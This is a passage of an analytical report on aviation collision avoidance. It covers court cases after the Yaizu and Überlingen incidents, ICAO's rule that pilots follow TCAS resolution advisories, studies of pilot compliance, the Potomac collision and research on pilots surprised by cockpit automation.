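Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions on 26 October 2010 by four votes to one. The defence had argued that the RA cancelled the controller's order, which made the descent the captain's own decision. The High Court had already rejected a version of this argument based on timing. The copilot read back the order and the captain started down within about five seconds, and the RA sounded during that time. The High Court thought that attributing the first two seconds to the controller and the rest to the captain was a formality far removed from what happened in the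 cockpit.

The captain had six reasons for continuing to descend. He feared that the 747 would stall if he climbed. He could see the DC-10 and thought he could avoid it by eye. He was already descending, and his idling engines would take time to build up the thrust for a climb. He assumed the controller was sending him below the DC-10 to separate them. He also did not know whether the DC-10 had a working TCAS, so he did not count on it to descend. The 747 could in fact have climbed without stalling, but nobody had properly passed the performance data on to crews.

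The majority held that his choice was not so abnormal that it broke the causal chain between the order and the injuries. An official circular stated that pilots who left their assigned height to follow an RA would not be breaking the law, but it did not establish which instruction took priority. The airline's manual required immediate obedience to an RA unless the captain judged it dangerous, which he did. The majority thought the mistaken order had greatly influenced him, and the six reasons support this view, since he was descending with idle engines because of the order and his belief about the controller's plan also came from it. The near miss therefore resulted from the danger that the order had created.

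Justice Ryuko Sakurai, a former official and the only dissenter, accepted that the order was a breach of duty and had triggered the near miss.

Sakurai denied that the controllers could have foreseen the result. They could not see RAs on their screens and learned of these RAs only after the aircraft had passed each other. Even if they could guess that TCAS would react, they had no reason to expect a pilot to do something as dangerous as flying against an RA. Sakurai also thought the chain of causation was broken. The captain had testified that the decision to fly against the RA was his own, it was objectively wrong, and he made it because the authorities and the airline had not told him what he needed to know.

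The majority has the better argument on causation. A captain who has never learned that an RA takes priority is more likely to obey the controller, so his lack of that information makes his choice more ordinary. The dissent seems stronger on foreseeability. The controllers had a general idea of how TCAS worked and a few seconds to act, yet the majority expected them to anticipate both the DC-10's RA and a captain who would defy his own. The High Court answered that a defendant need foresee only the basic course of events, which makes foreseeability much easier to establish.

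Suzuki points out that both sides relied on the absence of a rule. The majority used it to explain why the captain's descent was understandable, and the defence used it to argue that the system had failed. He adds that if the controller had been asleep, both crews would presumably have followed their RAs and passed safely. He is criticising a system in which a working safety device was more dangerous with a working controller than without one. A prosecutor could use the same example to show that the controller's order caused the near miss.

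The majority conceded that the missing rule and the missing performance data made it wrong to place the whole responsibility on the two controllers. This did not change the verdict, because a criminal court can take other people's contributions into account only in the sentence. The sentences were suspended, but Japanese public servants lose their jobs on such a conviction. The Japan Times reported that both were fired, and that they were the first controllers held criminally responsible for a near collision.

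### Managers in Bülach and a state in Konstanz

The controller on duty at Überlingen never stood trial. He was under investigation in February 2004 when a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed him to death. Swiss prosecutors turned to the controller's employer, the air navigation company Skyguide, after the BFU published its accident report that May. In August 2006 they charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide and negligently disturbing public transport and asked for suspended prison terms of six to 15 months.

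The district court in Bülach, near Zurich, gave its judgment in September 2007. It gave three managers suspended one-year sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, and acquitted the other four, according to *The Überlingen Case*, a presentation by two Eurocontrol staff members (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012). The judges found no intent to do harm. They convicted four of the defendants because they had known about safety deficiencies and had not corrected them when they had the opportunity. Nobody appealed.

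Starrantino and Finocchiaro see this as a shift from blaming the individuals closest to an accident towards blaming the company's leadership. The judgment fits that description and matches the systemic causes in the BFU's report, above all the tolerated custom of leaving one controller alone at night. But it is weak evidence of how a Swiss court would have treated the controller, because he was dead. If he had lived, prosecutors might well have charged him alongside the managers.

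A German court had meanwhile reached a different conclusion in a civil suit. Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, sued Germany for €2.6 million, and on 27 July 2006 the court in Konstanz ruled in its favour. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) quotes the central finding: "The sovereign task of securing air space has never been effectively transferred to Switzerland." Germany had let Skyguide control traffic over its southern edge for years, but the court held that the arrangement breached the German constitution. The state therefore still had the duty to secure that airspace and was liable for failing to perform it.

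Germany's responsibility came from the role it held, and did not require that any German official did anything wrong on the night. The presiding judge, Wilhelm Müller, said that the collision could have been avoided if the warning software and the telephone had been working. The court also found the pilots not at fault, although the BFU had named their descent against the RA as an immediate cause. This was a first-instance decision, and the judges left the amount of compensation for later. At the time, DHL and 19 insurers were also claiming €36 million from Germany, and Skyguide's insurer was suing Bashkirian for €2.5 million.

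### The families' case against the makers of TCAS

Relatives of 30 people who died on the Tupolev also sued Honeywell, based in New Jersey, and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), based in Arizona, the two American companies that made the TCAS model on both aircraft. They filed first in the United States, where a federal judge in New Jersey accepted the companies' argument that the case had too little connection with the place and sent it to Spain. The families filed again in Barcelona in April 2007. Under a 1973 Hague convention on product liability, the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state.

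The families alleged three defects: that the units had failed to reverse the RAs although the conditions for a reversal were met, that the makers had left a known weakness in the software although a correction (CP 112) existed, and that the pilot's guide did not make clear that a crew must obey an RA over a controller.

In March 2010 the Barcelona trial judge accepted only the complaint about the guide. She found that it had contributed to the Tupolev crew's mistake, alongside the failures of Swiss air traffic control and the crew's own conduct. She put ACSS's share at 20%, as Arizona law allowed, but held that New Jersey law did not let her reduce Honeywell's liability to account for parties nobody had sued in the case. For the financial loss from one death, for example, she ordered Honeywell to pay $125,813 and ACSS to pay $25,163, a fifth as much. The awards totaled about $10.5 million,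 an average of $349,000 for each person who died.

In May 2012 the appeal court in Barcelona went much further and held the two makers solely responsible. It found defects in design, manufacture and information, and called them the "final cause" of the collision. It raised the total to about $66 million, even though several families had already settled with Honeywell. Starrantino and Finocchiaro concluded that American defendants can no longer assume that moving a case to Europe will make it cheaper.

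The appeal court's finding about manufacture contradicted the BFU's conclusion that the conditions for a reversal were never met. The court relied on the unit's memory, which sometimes showed the same height for four seconds running, and inferred that the unit was processing heights too slowly and had missed a gap of more than 100 ft. The makers replied that the memory stored heights only in steps of 128 ft, so an unchanged figure did not show slow processing. The arithmetic mostly supports them. An aircraft takes over six seconds to descend 128 ft at 1,200 ft a minute, and about four at 1,900 ft a minute. The figure should change after about three seconds only at the steepest rates, around 2,400 ft a minute. The trial judge had thought it possible, or even probable, that the gap had exceeded 100 ft, but wanted more certainty.

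Spain's Supreme Court declined to reweigh this evidence in *Sentencia 649/2014* (13 January 2015), because it could correct findings of fact only if they were plainly wrong or arbitrary. It dealt instead with what the makers were liable for.

ACSS argued that TCAS had not endangered anyone and that, at worst, it had been useless, which was a matter for the airline that bought it. The judges disagreed. They held that when a product is meant to prevent harm, its manufacturer can be liable for a defect that stops it from doing so, even if someone else created the danger.

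The judges nevertheless cleared the makers of TCAS of liability for its design. Aviation authorities approve the design in detail, and manufacturers must build what was approved and may not change it without permission. The makers said that the authorities had never approved CP 112 and had accepted only a revised version, in 2009. This part of the judgment leaves a gap for the families of future victims, because the makers can know of a weakness for years without being liable for it, and the regulator who could order a correction is not a defendant.

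That excuse did not apply to the pilot's guide. Under the law of both states, a product is defective if its maker omits reasonable instructions or warnings that could have reduced a foreseeable risk. ACSS argued that the guide was clear and written for professionals, and that three experts had said so. It had a case, although calling TCAS a "backup" had obscured the priority that the guide gave to RAs. The trial judge had found that neither aircraft's manual gave RAs absolute priority, and she traced this to the makers' guide, on which the airlines had based their manuals and training.

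The Supreme Court thought her conclusion reasonable. TCAS had only recently become compulsory in European airspace, and some pilots flying there came from countries that did not require it, such as Russia, so the guide needed to be especially clear. The judges also noted that the BFU had recommended improving it. It is less certain how much difference a better guide would have made, because the Tupolev's own manual already prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA and the crew made one anyway. But the families only had to prove that a better guide would more likely than not have made a difference.

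The judges then returned to the other causes, which the appeal court had set aside. They described the failings of Swiss air traffic control as numerous and serious, and stressed that pilots rely on it. Arizona law divides liability among everyone who contributed to an injury, so the judges cut ACSS's awards by half to reflect the Swiss share, reducing one from $1.5 million to $750,000. New Jersey law did not allow liability to be divided with parties outside the lawsuit, so Honeywell got no reduction on that ground. The two companies had made the same product with the same guide, but they bore different shares of liability because their headquarters were in different states.

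### The dispute over prosecuting controllers

Pilots' and controllers' organisations objected more to the criminal trial itself than to the details of the Japanese judgments. After the High Court's ruling, the Flight Safety Foundation and the international federations of airline pilots and air traffic controllers issued a joint statement, published by ATC Network as *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction*. They appealed to just culture, the principle that front-line staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, unless these involve gross negligence or wilful violations. They wrote that nobody had suggested the controllers meant any harm, and that prosecuting such people creates "a climate of fear" that makes flying less safe.

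The fear is that prosecution will hinder accident investigations, since a controller who may go to prison for a slip of the tongue has good reason to keep quiet about it. The Japan Times made the same point in an editorial after the Supreme Court's decision. According to FlightGlobal, the controllers' federation also complained that using material from an official investigation as evidence in court went against the international aviation convention. However, Suzuki could not establish whether the Tokyo courts had admitted the investigators' report or how they had treated it.

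The Japanese pilots' union, ALPA Japan, raised a separate objection in *Unjust Verdict on Two Controllers* (2008), that punishing individuals does not prevent the next accident when the cause lies in a large and complex system. Suzuki agrees, and thinks criminal law is badly suited to such cases because it tends to hold whoever was nearest to the harm responsible. A prosecutor can easily prove that a trainee said the wrong number, but would find it far harder to prove that someone who wrote a manual or developed the RA logic committed a crime.

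Justice Koji Miyakawa, who presided over the Supreme Court panel, argued for prosecution in a separate opinion. He thought the near miss would not have happened if the two controllers had been concentrating on their work. They forgot an aircraft, named the wrong flight and then missed the read-back that would have exposed the mistake, and many passengers were hurt. Miyakawa accepted that the system did too little to keep human error from causing an accident, but he held that controllers must still take the care required of them under existing conditions. He wrote that exempting such conduct from criminal liability for the sake of better investigations would offend the public's common sense.

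His argument has some force. Passengers cannot protect themselves against a controller's mistake, and few other professionals who injure people through carelessness can expect immunity because their candour is useful. The claim in the joint statement also goes further than its own definition supports, because that definition allows punishment for gross negligence, which does not require intent. The disagreement is over whether the controllers were grossly negligent. The Supreme Court did not have to decide that, because it convicted them of an ordinary breach of their professional duty of care. The Bülach convictions are easier to reconcile with just culture, because the managers were not front-line staff and had far longer than a few seconds to act.

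Neither side offered figures on whether prosecutions reduce reporting, so the climate of fear remains a plausible prediction. Sakurai called it an important question for the future, while Miyakawa dismissed it. Suzuki cites one of the defence lawyers, who made a more practical objection to Miyakawa's remedy, that telling people to concentrate harder ignores what psychologists know about error. Suzuki also asks how the controllers were supposed to maintain the required concentration, which Miyakawa did not explain. The accident investigators had proposed a more specific remedy, showing RAs on the controllers' screens.

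## The rule to follow the collision warning, and how often pilots obey it

Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even when a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, began the change after Japanese investigators reported in July 2002 on the Yaizu near miss. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the agency wrote to governments that August asking for urgent action. Its council then adopted a standard, applicable from 27 November 2003, that requires airlines to include collision-avoidance procedures and training requirements in their operations manuals. The council also amended the pilots' procedures that year. In the August letter, ICAO (2002) pointed out that its 1997 training objectives already included following the RA when it conflicts with a controller's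 instruction, but the operating procedures never had.

Under the amended text, published by ICAO (2003), a pilot must follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. The pilot must follow the RA even if a controller gives a contrary instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. The rule also applies when the pilot can see another aircraft, because it may not be the one that triggered the RA, and appearances can be misleading at night.

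ICAO has this rule because the controller may not know about a resolution advisory (RA), and because a crew that flies against a coordinated RA may hit the aircraft it is trying to avoid. Both problems occurred at Überlingen.

Pilots may decline to follow a resolution advisory (RA) for safety reasons, but they may never fly opposite to it. A captain who got a climb RA and feared a stall, like the 747's captain off Yaizu, could now level off but not keep descending. FlightGlobal quotes safety advice that pilots who get a climb RA near their maximum altitude should climb at least a little.

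### What the rule asks of the controller

Once a pilot reports an RA, ICAO bars controllers from interfering until the pilot reports returning to the clearance, meaning the route and height the controller had assigned. This rule was already in force at the time of Überlingen. The controller can still tell the crew about other traffic. Because controllers can't separate aircraft they aren't allowed to direct, ICAO's procedures also suspend the controller's responsibility for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The suspension starts when the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the RA, or when the pilot reports the RA. It ends when the controller acknowledges that the crew has resumed the clearance, or when a crew that is resuming it accepts a new one.

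According to the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022), American controllers must not knowingly contradict a resolution advisory (RA), and they must still give the crew any help it requests.

These rules work poorly until the crew reports the RA, which took 23 seconds at Überlingen. Until then, the controller may no longer be responsible for separation without knowing it, and can contradict an RA without breaking any rule. EUROCONTROL (2007) described an encounter in which a controller gave two airliners instructions that contradicted both their RAs. Both crews followed TCAS and passed 1,080 ft apart. The same bulletin lists unclear pilot reports, such as "We had a TCAS", which leave the controller to guess what the aircraft is doing.

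### Nine million flight hours of radar data

Many transponders send details of an RA to ground radar, so researchers can compare the command with what the aircraft did. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for Eurocontrol in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using 12 months of recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first RAs. In 84% of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an RA.

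The analysis was limited to the 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, because a shorter one may be over before a pilot can respond. Almost two thirds were orders to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height and another aircraft is 1,000 ft beyond it. TCAS does not account for the fact that the crew is about to level off anyway. Another 144 of the 1,176 RAs set limits on vertical speed that the radar messages did not include, which left 1,032 to assess.

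Their first method compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required. They classed an RA as "followed" if the aircraft had reached the required speed, "excessive" if the pilot had overshot it, "not followed" if the response was too weak, and "opposite" if the aircraft was moving the wrong way. They repeated the assessment at 12 and 16 seconds for RAs that lasted that long.

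| Response to first RA | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Not followed (too weak) | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| RAs assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |

The 34% includes pilots who obeyed TCAS late, so it does not mean that a third of pilots did the reverse of what they were told. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 ft a minute when its crew is told to level off. ICAO's standard pilot takes five seconds to react and then reduces the climb by about 480 ft a minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 ft a minute, so this method would probably count a textbook response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most opposite responses to level-off orders during a climb were late rather than reversed. Some were very late,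 though, and one pilot took more than 20 seconds to comply.

After comments on their first edition, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that measures how much the vertical speed has changed. It allows for the five-second reaction time, normal acceleration and errors in the radar data. By this method, 55% of pilots were following the RA after eight seconds, 31% were responding too weakly, 9% were not responding and 1% were going the opposite way. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may overcount opposite responses, but they want recordings from the aircraft to settle the question.

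FlightGlobal's report on the 2020 edition gave a different figure, a 33% rate of opposite responses across all first RAs, which became 34% after corrections to the data. For climb and descend orders alone, the highest rate it gave was 22%. The 33% and 22% figures both come from the first method.

The results for climb and descend orders, the kind issued at Yaizu and Überlingen, are harder to explain away. At most about a third of pilots flew them correctly, whichever method the researchers used and however long after the order they checked. The later figures may understate compliance, because a well-flown climb can end the RA early and drop out of the sample. But at eight seconds, by the second method, 15 of the 22 crews told to climb from level flight had not responded, and none of the 16 told to descend from level flight was fully following the order. These samples are small, but they are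 relevant to Überlingen, where both crews were flying almost level when their RAs sounded.

TCAS strengthened or reversed its first command in only about 30 cases, and in more than half of them the pilot responded too weakly or went the wrong way. The improved reversal logic in version 7.1 therefore gives less protection than it could.

It is uncertain how much danger weak or opposite responses add. In close encounters where the crew was told to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 ft apart vertically when the crew complied, 295 ft when they responded too weakly and 60 ft when they did the opposite. These averages come from 4, 12 and 2 cases, respectively. The radar recordings also can't show why pilots responded as they did.

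### Why pilots report fewer failures

Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, covers 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries about the five years to 2017. Eurocontrol's safety group wanted the survey because existing estimates of the share of resolution advisories (RAs) that pilots failed to follow ranged from 1% to 35%. The analysts concluded that the share was probably around 11%.

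The most common reason, given for 45% of these events, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. In 15% the RA ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. The analysts thought that about 38% of the failures might be legitimate, but they did not accept having the other aircraft in sight as a valid reason.

Much of the gap between 11% in the survey and 62% in the first radar result comes from different definitions of failure. A pilot who climbs too slowly will probably remember following the RA, but the radar study records a weak response. The second radar method gives about 10%, very close to the survey, if only pilots who did nothing or went the wrong way count as failures. The match may be partly luck, since the survey was worldwide and relied on memory, and pilots who had ignored an RA may have been less willing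 to answer. Still, it suggests that slow and weak responses are a much bigger problem than outright refusal. Training that only tells pilots to obey won't help those who respond too weakly but think they followed the RA.

Newer compliance figures are hard to find. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the second method to its shared flight-data system in 2025, but its announcement contains no compliance rates. *Resolution advisories* (FOCA, 2025), from the Swiss regulator, reports more RAs from 2022 to 2024 than in earlier years, possibly because more aircraft carried working transponders, but does not report how many pilots complied. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier article on the radar study, notes that airlines regularly check their own crews but typically keep the results to themselves. The 2022 edition is therefore still the best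 public evidence, although it may no longer describe current practice.

### The 2011 near collision over Switzerland

On 10 June 2011, a Hahn Air business jet was climbing out of Zurich towards 27,000 ft as a Germanwings Airbus A319 came down from almost the opposite direction. Geneva controllers had cleared the Airbus to 25,000 ft, but their computer system showed 28,000 ft, and five controllers missed the discrepancy. They recognised the conflict too late to prevent resolution advisories in both aircraft.

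According to FlightGlobal, both crews obeyed at once, and the business jet kept climbing. Controllers ordered both aircraft to turn left. Then the Geneva controller, who believed there was no time to consult other sectors, told the business jet to descend to 26,000 ft. Its crew confirmed the instruction and abandoned the climb 14 seconds after the RA began. TCAS kept commanding a climb for another 18 seconds. At their closest, the aircraft were 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 ft vertically.

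At Überlingen, the BFU thought the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller largely because his order came before the RA. The business jet's crew were already following their RA when the controller contradicted it, so the same explanation doesn't apply to them. They were experienced management pilots, and their company's procedures required them to keep following the RA. The investigators found no explanation for why they obeyed the controller instead.

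The controllers' instructions to turn left were less dangerous than the order to descend, because RAs are only vertical and a crew can usually turn as instructed while climbing as TCAS commands. European law, as quoted in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, reflects this by requiring pilots to follow an RA even if it conflicts with the "vertical element" of a controller's instruction.

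The incident shows that a clear rule and experienced pilots are not always enough to ensure that a crew follows a resolution advisory (RA). It doesn't show how often controllers lead crews not to follow one. Controller influence is not among the three most common reasons in the pilot survey, and the published radar results do not separate out such cases.

### Training, controllers' screens and autopilots

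Most pilots get little practice with real RAs. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot flying 750 hours a year in that airspace would expect one about every nine years. Simulators can fill the gap. In the survey, pilots whose simulator training included unannounced RAs tended to react better to real ones. But training often left out some of the harder manoeuvres, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, which featured only around 30% of the time.

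IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants airlines to train crews to follow RAs even when they think they can see the other aircraft, which is the most common reason for disobeying. For weak responses, IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020) recommends reviewing flight recordings with the crew afterwards so they can learn from them. This makes sense if pilots do not realise how slowly they responded. But the evidence that training works is limited, because the survey compared pilots' own accounts and was not an experiment.

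Airlines can also reduce the number of unnecessary RAs. IATA advises pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 ft a minute in the last 1,000 ft before their assigned height, unless a controller instructs otherwise. This should prevent many level-off orders, and fewer needless warnings may help pilots take the remaining ones seriously. The controllers' federation has asked its members not to make pilots maintain a high vertical speed without good reason.

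Showing resolution advisories (RAs) to controllers would address the delay before a pilot reports one. The Japanese investigators proposed it after Yaizu, and ICAO listed it for further study in 2003. The radar study shows that the necessary messages already reach the ground, but they arrive late. The tracking system in the study updated every four seconds, and the radar at Überlingen took 12 seconds to refresh. The Überlingen controller repeated his order only seven seconds after the RA, so a display might not have stopped him. A display would have had a better chance of helping in the Swiss incident, because the crew followed the RA for 14 seconds before turning back.

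Displaying RAs to controllers would also raise questions about responsibility. ICAO's ban on intervening applies only once the pilot reports an RA, so the rule would have to cover what a controller should do on seeing an unreported RA or a crew flying against one. Controllers could also no longer argue in their defence that they cannot see RAs, a fact that Justice Sakurai's dissent in the Yaizu case partly relied on.

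Airbus offers an autopilot that flies the RA. IATA and Eurocontrol say it reduces overreaction and means the pilot doesn't have to switch modes during the manoeuvre. It should also remove much of the delay that the radar study found. The pilot would then have to take over to disobey, which might have helped the Swiss crew stay in the climb. The pilot still has to check that the autopilot is flying the manoeuvre correctly, which is the kind of rapid monitoring Bainbridge thought people do badly. If TCAS receives a false height from the other aircraft, the autopilot could also fly a bad command before anyone notices.

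The radar study cannot show whether this autopilot improves compliance, because Michalski and Drozdowski did not separate aircraft that had it from those that did not. By the second method, 61% of crews in the Airbus A320 family were following their RAs after eight seconds, compared with 54% in the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900, but the study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing overall.

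A new system called ACAS X is meant to improve the advisories. Its version for airliners, ACAS Xa, combines transponder replies with the positions and speeds that other aircraft broadcast, and uses probabilities to estimate the danger. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US accident investigation agency, cites FAA simulations in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts. Engineers finished the standard in 2018, but Europe accepted it only in March 2025, and no airline was using the system when the report came out in January 2026.

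ACAS X was designed to use the same cockpit alerts as TCAS, so a pilot who responds slowly now could respond just as slowly to the new system. Pilots would also get fewer resolution advisories, which is an advantage if most of those eliminated are unnecessary, but it would give pilots even less practice at responding.

### Why there was no RA over the Potomac

Pilots can only follow an RA if their TCAS issues one. In 14 days of European radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, 0.6% of the total, with TCAS in a mode that issues traffic advisories but no RAs. They counted only periods of at least five minutes above 10,000 ft. They think crews had selected the wrong mode in most cases. Pilots can easily miss this mistake because nearby aircraft still appear on the display.

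TCAS switches to this mode automatically near the ground, suppressing all RAs below about 900 ft when an aircraft is descending and below about 1,100 ft when it is climbing. The designers wanted to avoid needless alerts, particularly those that aircraft waiting to take off would trigger in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, but according to the NTSB, nobody lowered the limits in response.

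On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier, but the spoken alert, "Traffic, traffic", did not indicate where to look. The airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy preparing to land. No RA followed because the jet was already too low. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but that the design was ineffective in this situation.

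Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not have been enough, because the new system has the same height limits. In the NTSB's simulations, it gave the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but issued no RA. When the investigators changed the logic to allow RAs down to 300 ft, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. They also simulated the Army helicopter with ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development. This reduced the risk by more than half without changing the jet's height limits.

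These benefits depend on the crew following the RA. The NTSB thought the jet's pilots probably would have, because the airline had trained them to respond promptly even against a controller's instruction. There is some reason for doubt, since 46% of the RAs that surveyed pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 ft. But most of those pilots had decided to rely on seeing the other aircraft, and the NTSB thought the jet's busy crew probably had not made a focused search for the helicopter. The NTSB's assumption is therefore reasonable, although a prompt response was less certain than the 90% figure might suggest.

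Lower limits could also bring back the needless alerts that the designers wanted to avoid. TCAS already issues many RAs when pilots are safely keeping apart by eye, because it does not allow for the smaller distances that are safe when pilots can see each other. Near an airport, a false order to climb can make a crew abandon a landing. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them. The NTSB separately recommended ACAS X for new airliners and for existing ones that must carry TCAS.

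The missing RA was the last of several failures. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* gives the probable cause as the FAA's unsafe placement and inadequate review of helicopter routes, and too much reliance on pilots keeping apart by eye. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 ft over the river's eastern shore would have had only about 75 ft of vertical separation from a jet on the normal approach to that runway.

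## Studies of pilots surprised by their own autopilots

A loud voice announces a resolution advisory, but when an autopilot changes what it is doing, often the only sign is a few different letters on a screen. In the 1980s airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" airliners, in which screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management system could fly a programmed route from shortly after takeoff to landing. Pilots soon reported that they could not always tell what the system was doing.

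Earl Wiener, an American human-factors researcher, surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA in 1986 and 1987. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports that, among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them and about 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Wiener summarized the complaints as three questions that pilots kept asking: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next?

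To learn what the surprises consisted of, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then both at Ohio State University, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds said the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots new to glass cockpits reported such gaps more often (54%) than the 19 who had flown one before (11%). Pilots who had had problems with the automation had more reason to reply, so the percentages may be too high.

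More than 60 of the reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer plans and flies the climb or descent. In one case a controller kept a crew at 29,000 ft instead of the planned 31,000 ft, and the crew did not enter the new height in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 ft a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. Another 28 reports described modes that changed without a command from the pilot.

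### An hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods then designed a simulated flight around these problems. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator, which had all the relevant instruments but did not move. Fourteen had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played both the other pilot and the controller, while an observer sat behind and took notes. The pilots had to carry out routine tasks, such as changing the route, and cope with some unusual events. In quiet moments they also answered questions about what the automation would do next.

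Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks. The pilots as a group did much worse when the situation was unusual or when they had to predict what the system would do.

| Task or question | Pilots out of 20 with a complete answer |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| Which two main throttle modes the display will show during takeoff | 5 |
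| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode, which follows radio beams to the runway | 3 |

The correct answer to the takeoff question included disconnecting the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle controls the engines and moves the levers to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing the thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of them realised their omission when asked about it directly. One of the four who gave the right procedure did not know why disconnecting it mattered.

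The pilots answered this question before takeoff and never had to stop the aircraft, so the result is better evidence of a gap in knowledge than of a failure to act. Two of them argued that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods were not convinced, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has little reason to hold them.

Later in the flight, the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the related symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The Zurich controller in the Überlingen collision had a similar problem, because his screen did not show that the conflict alert was missing.

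Experience helped pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six new pilots entered a target at least once and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. But many experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards. Sarter and Woods think pilots get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose what they don't understand.

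Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose such gaps, so the results do not show how often the gaps matter in service. They also had no comparison group in an older cockpit, where pilots might have made different mistakes.

### How a surprise develops

Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings brought this work together in a 1997 handbook chapter, "Automation Surprises", and Woods and Sarter restated its account a year later. The sequence they describe is easiest to follow in the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods had already analysed.

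An automation surprise starts with a change of mode that the pilot did not intend. The automation may change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or its speed becomes unsafe, or the change may be a side effect of a command given for another purpose. At Bangalore the aircraft had come within 200 ft of the height the crew had set, which put the autopilot into a phase for levelling off. When the pilot selected a lower height during that phase, the automation also switched to a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the autopilot lowered the nose to maintain speed, regardless of any height limits programmed for the approach.

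The display showed the new mode only as a changed label among many other indications. Pilots had no particular reason to look for the label unless they knew that selecting a new height could change the mode and realised that the aircraft was so close to its earlier target.

Crews usually notice that something is wrong only when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, for example when it flies through the height at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. The crew at Bangalore discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, which was too late because the engines were at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot knew before that, though their inference fits the sequence of events.

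### "3.3" and "33" near Strasbourg

A mode error can occur even when the automation changes nothing by itself. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg in cloud flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 ft a minute.

On the A320, pilots can set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. They use the same knob and window for both, and press a button to switch between them. At the time, the window left off the last two zeros of a vertical speed, so 3,300 ft a minute appeared as "-33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". A label near the number showed which mode was active.

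An aircraft on approach at 137 knots covers about 13,900 ft a minute over the ground. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058, so at that angle the aircraft descends about 800 ft a minute (0.058 × 13,900). Entering nearly the same digits in the other mode makes it descend four times as fast, at an angle of about 13 degrees. Starting from 5,000 ft, the Strasbourg aircraft took about 45 seconds to reach the mountainside at 2,620 ft. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis by a German research group, gives the correct altitude at that point as about 4,300 ft.

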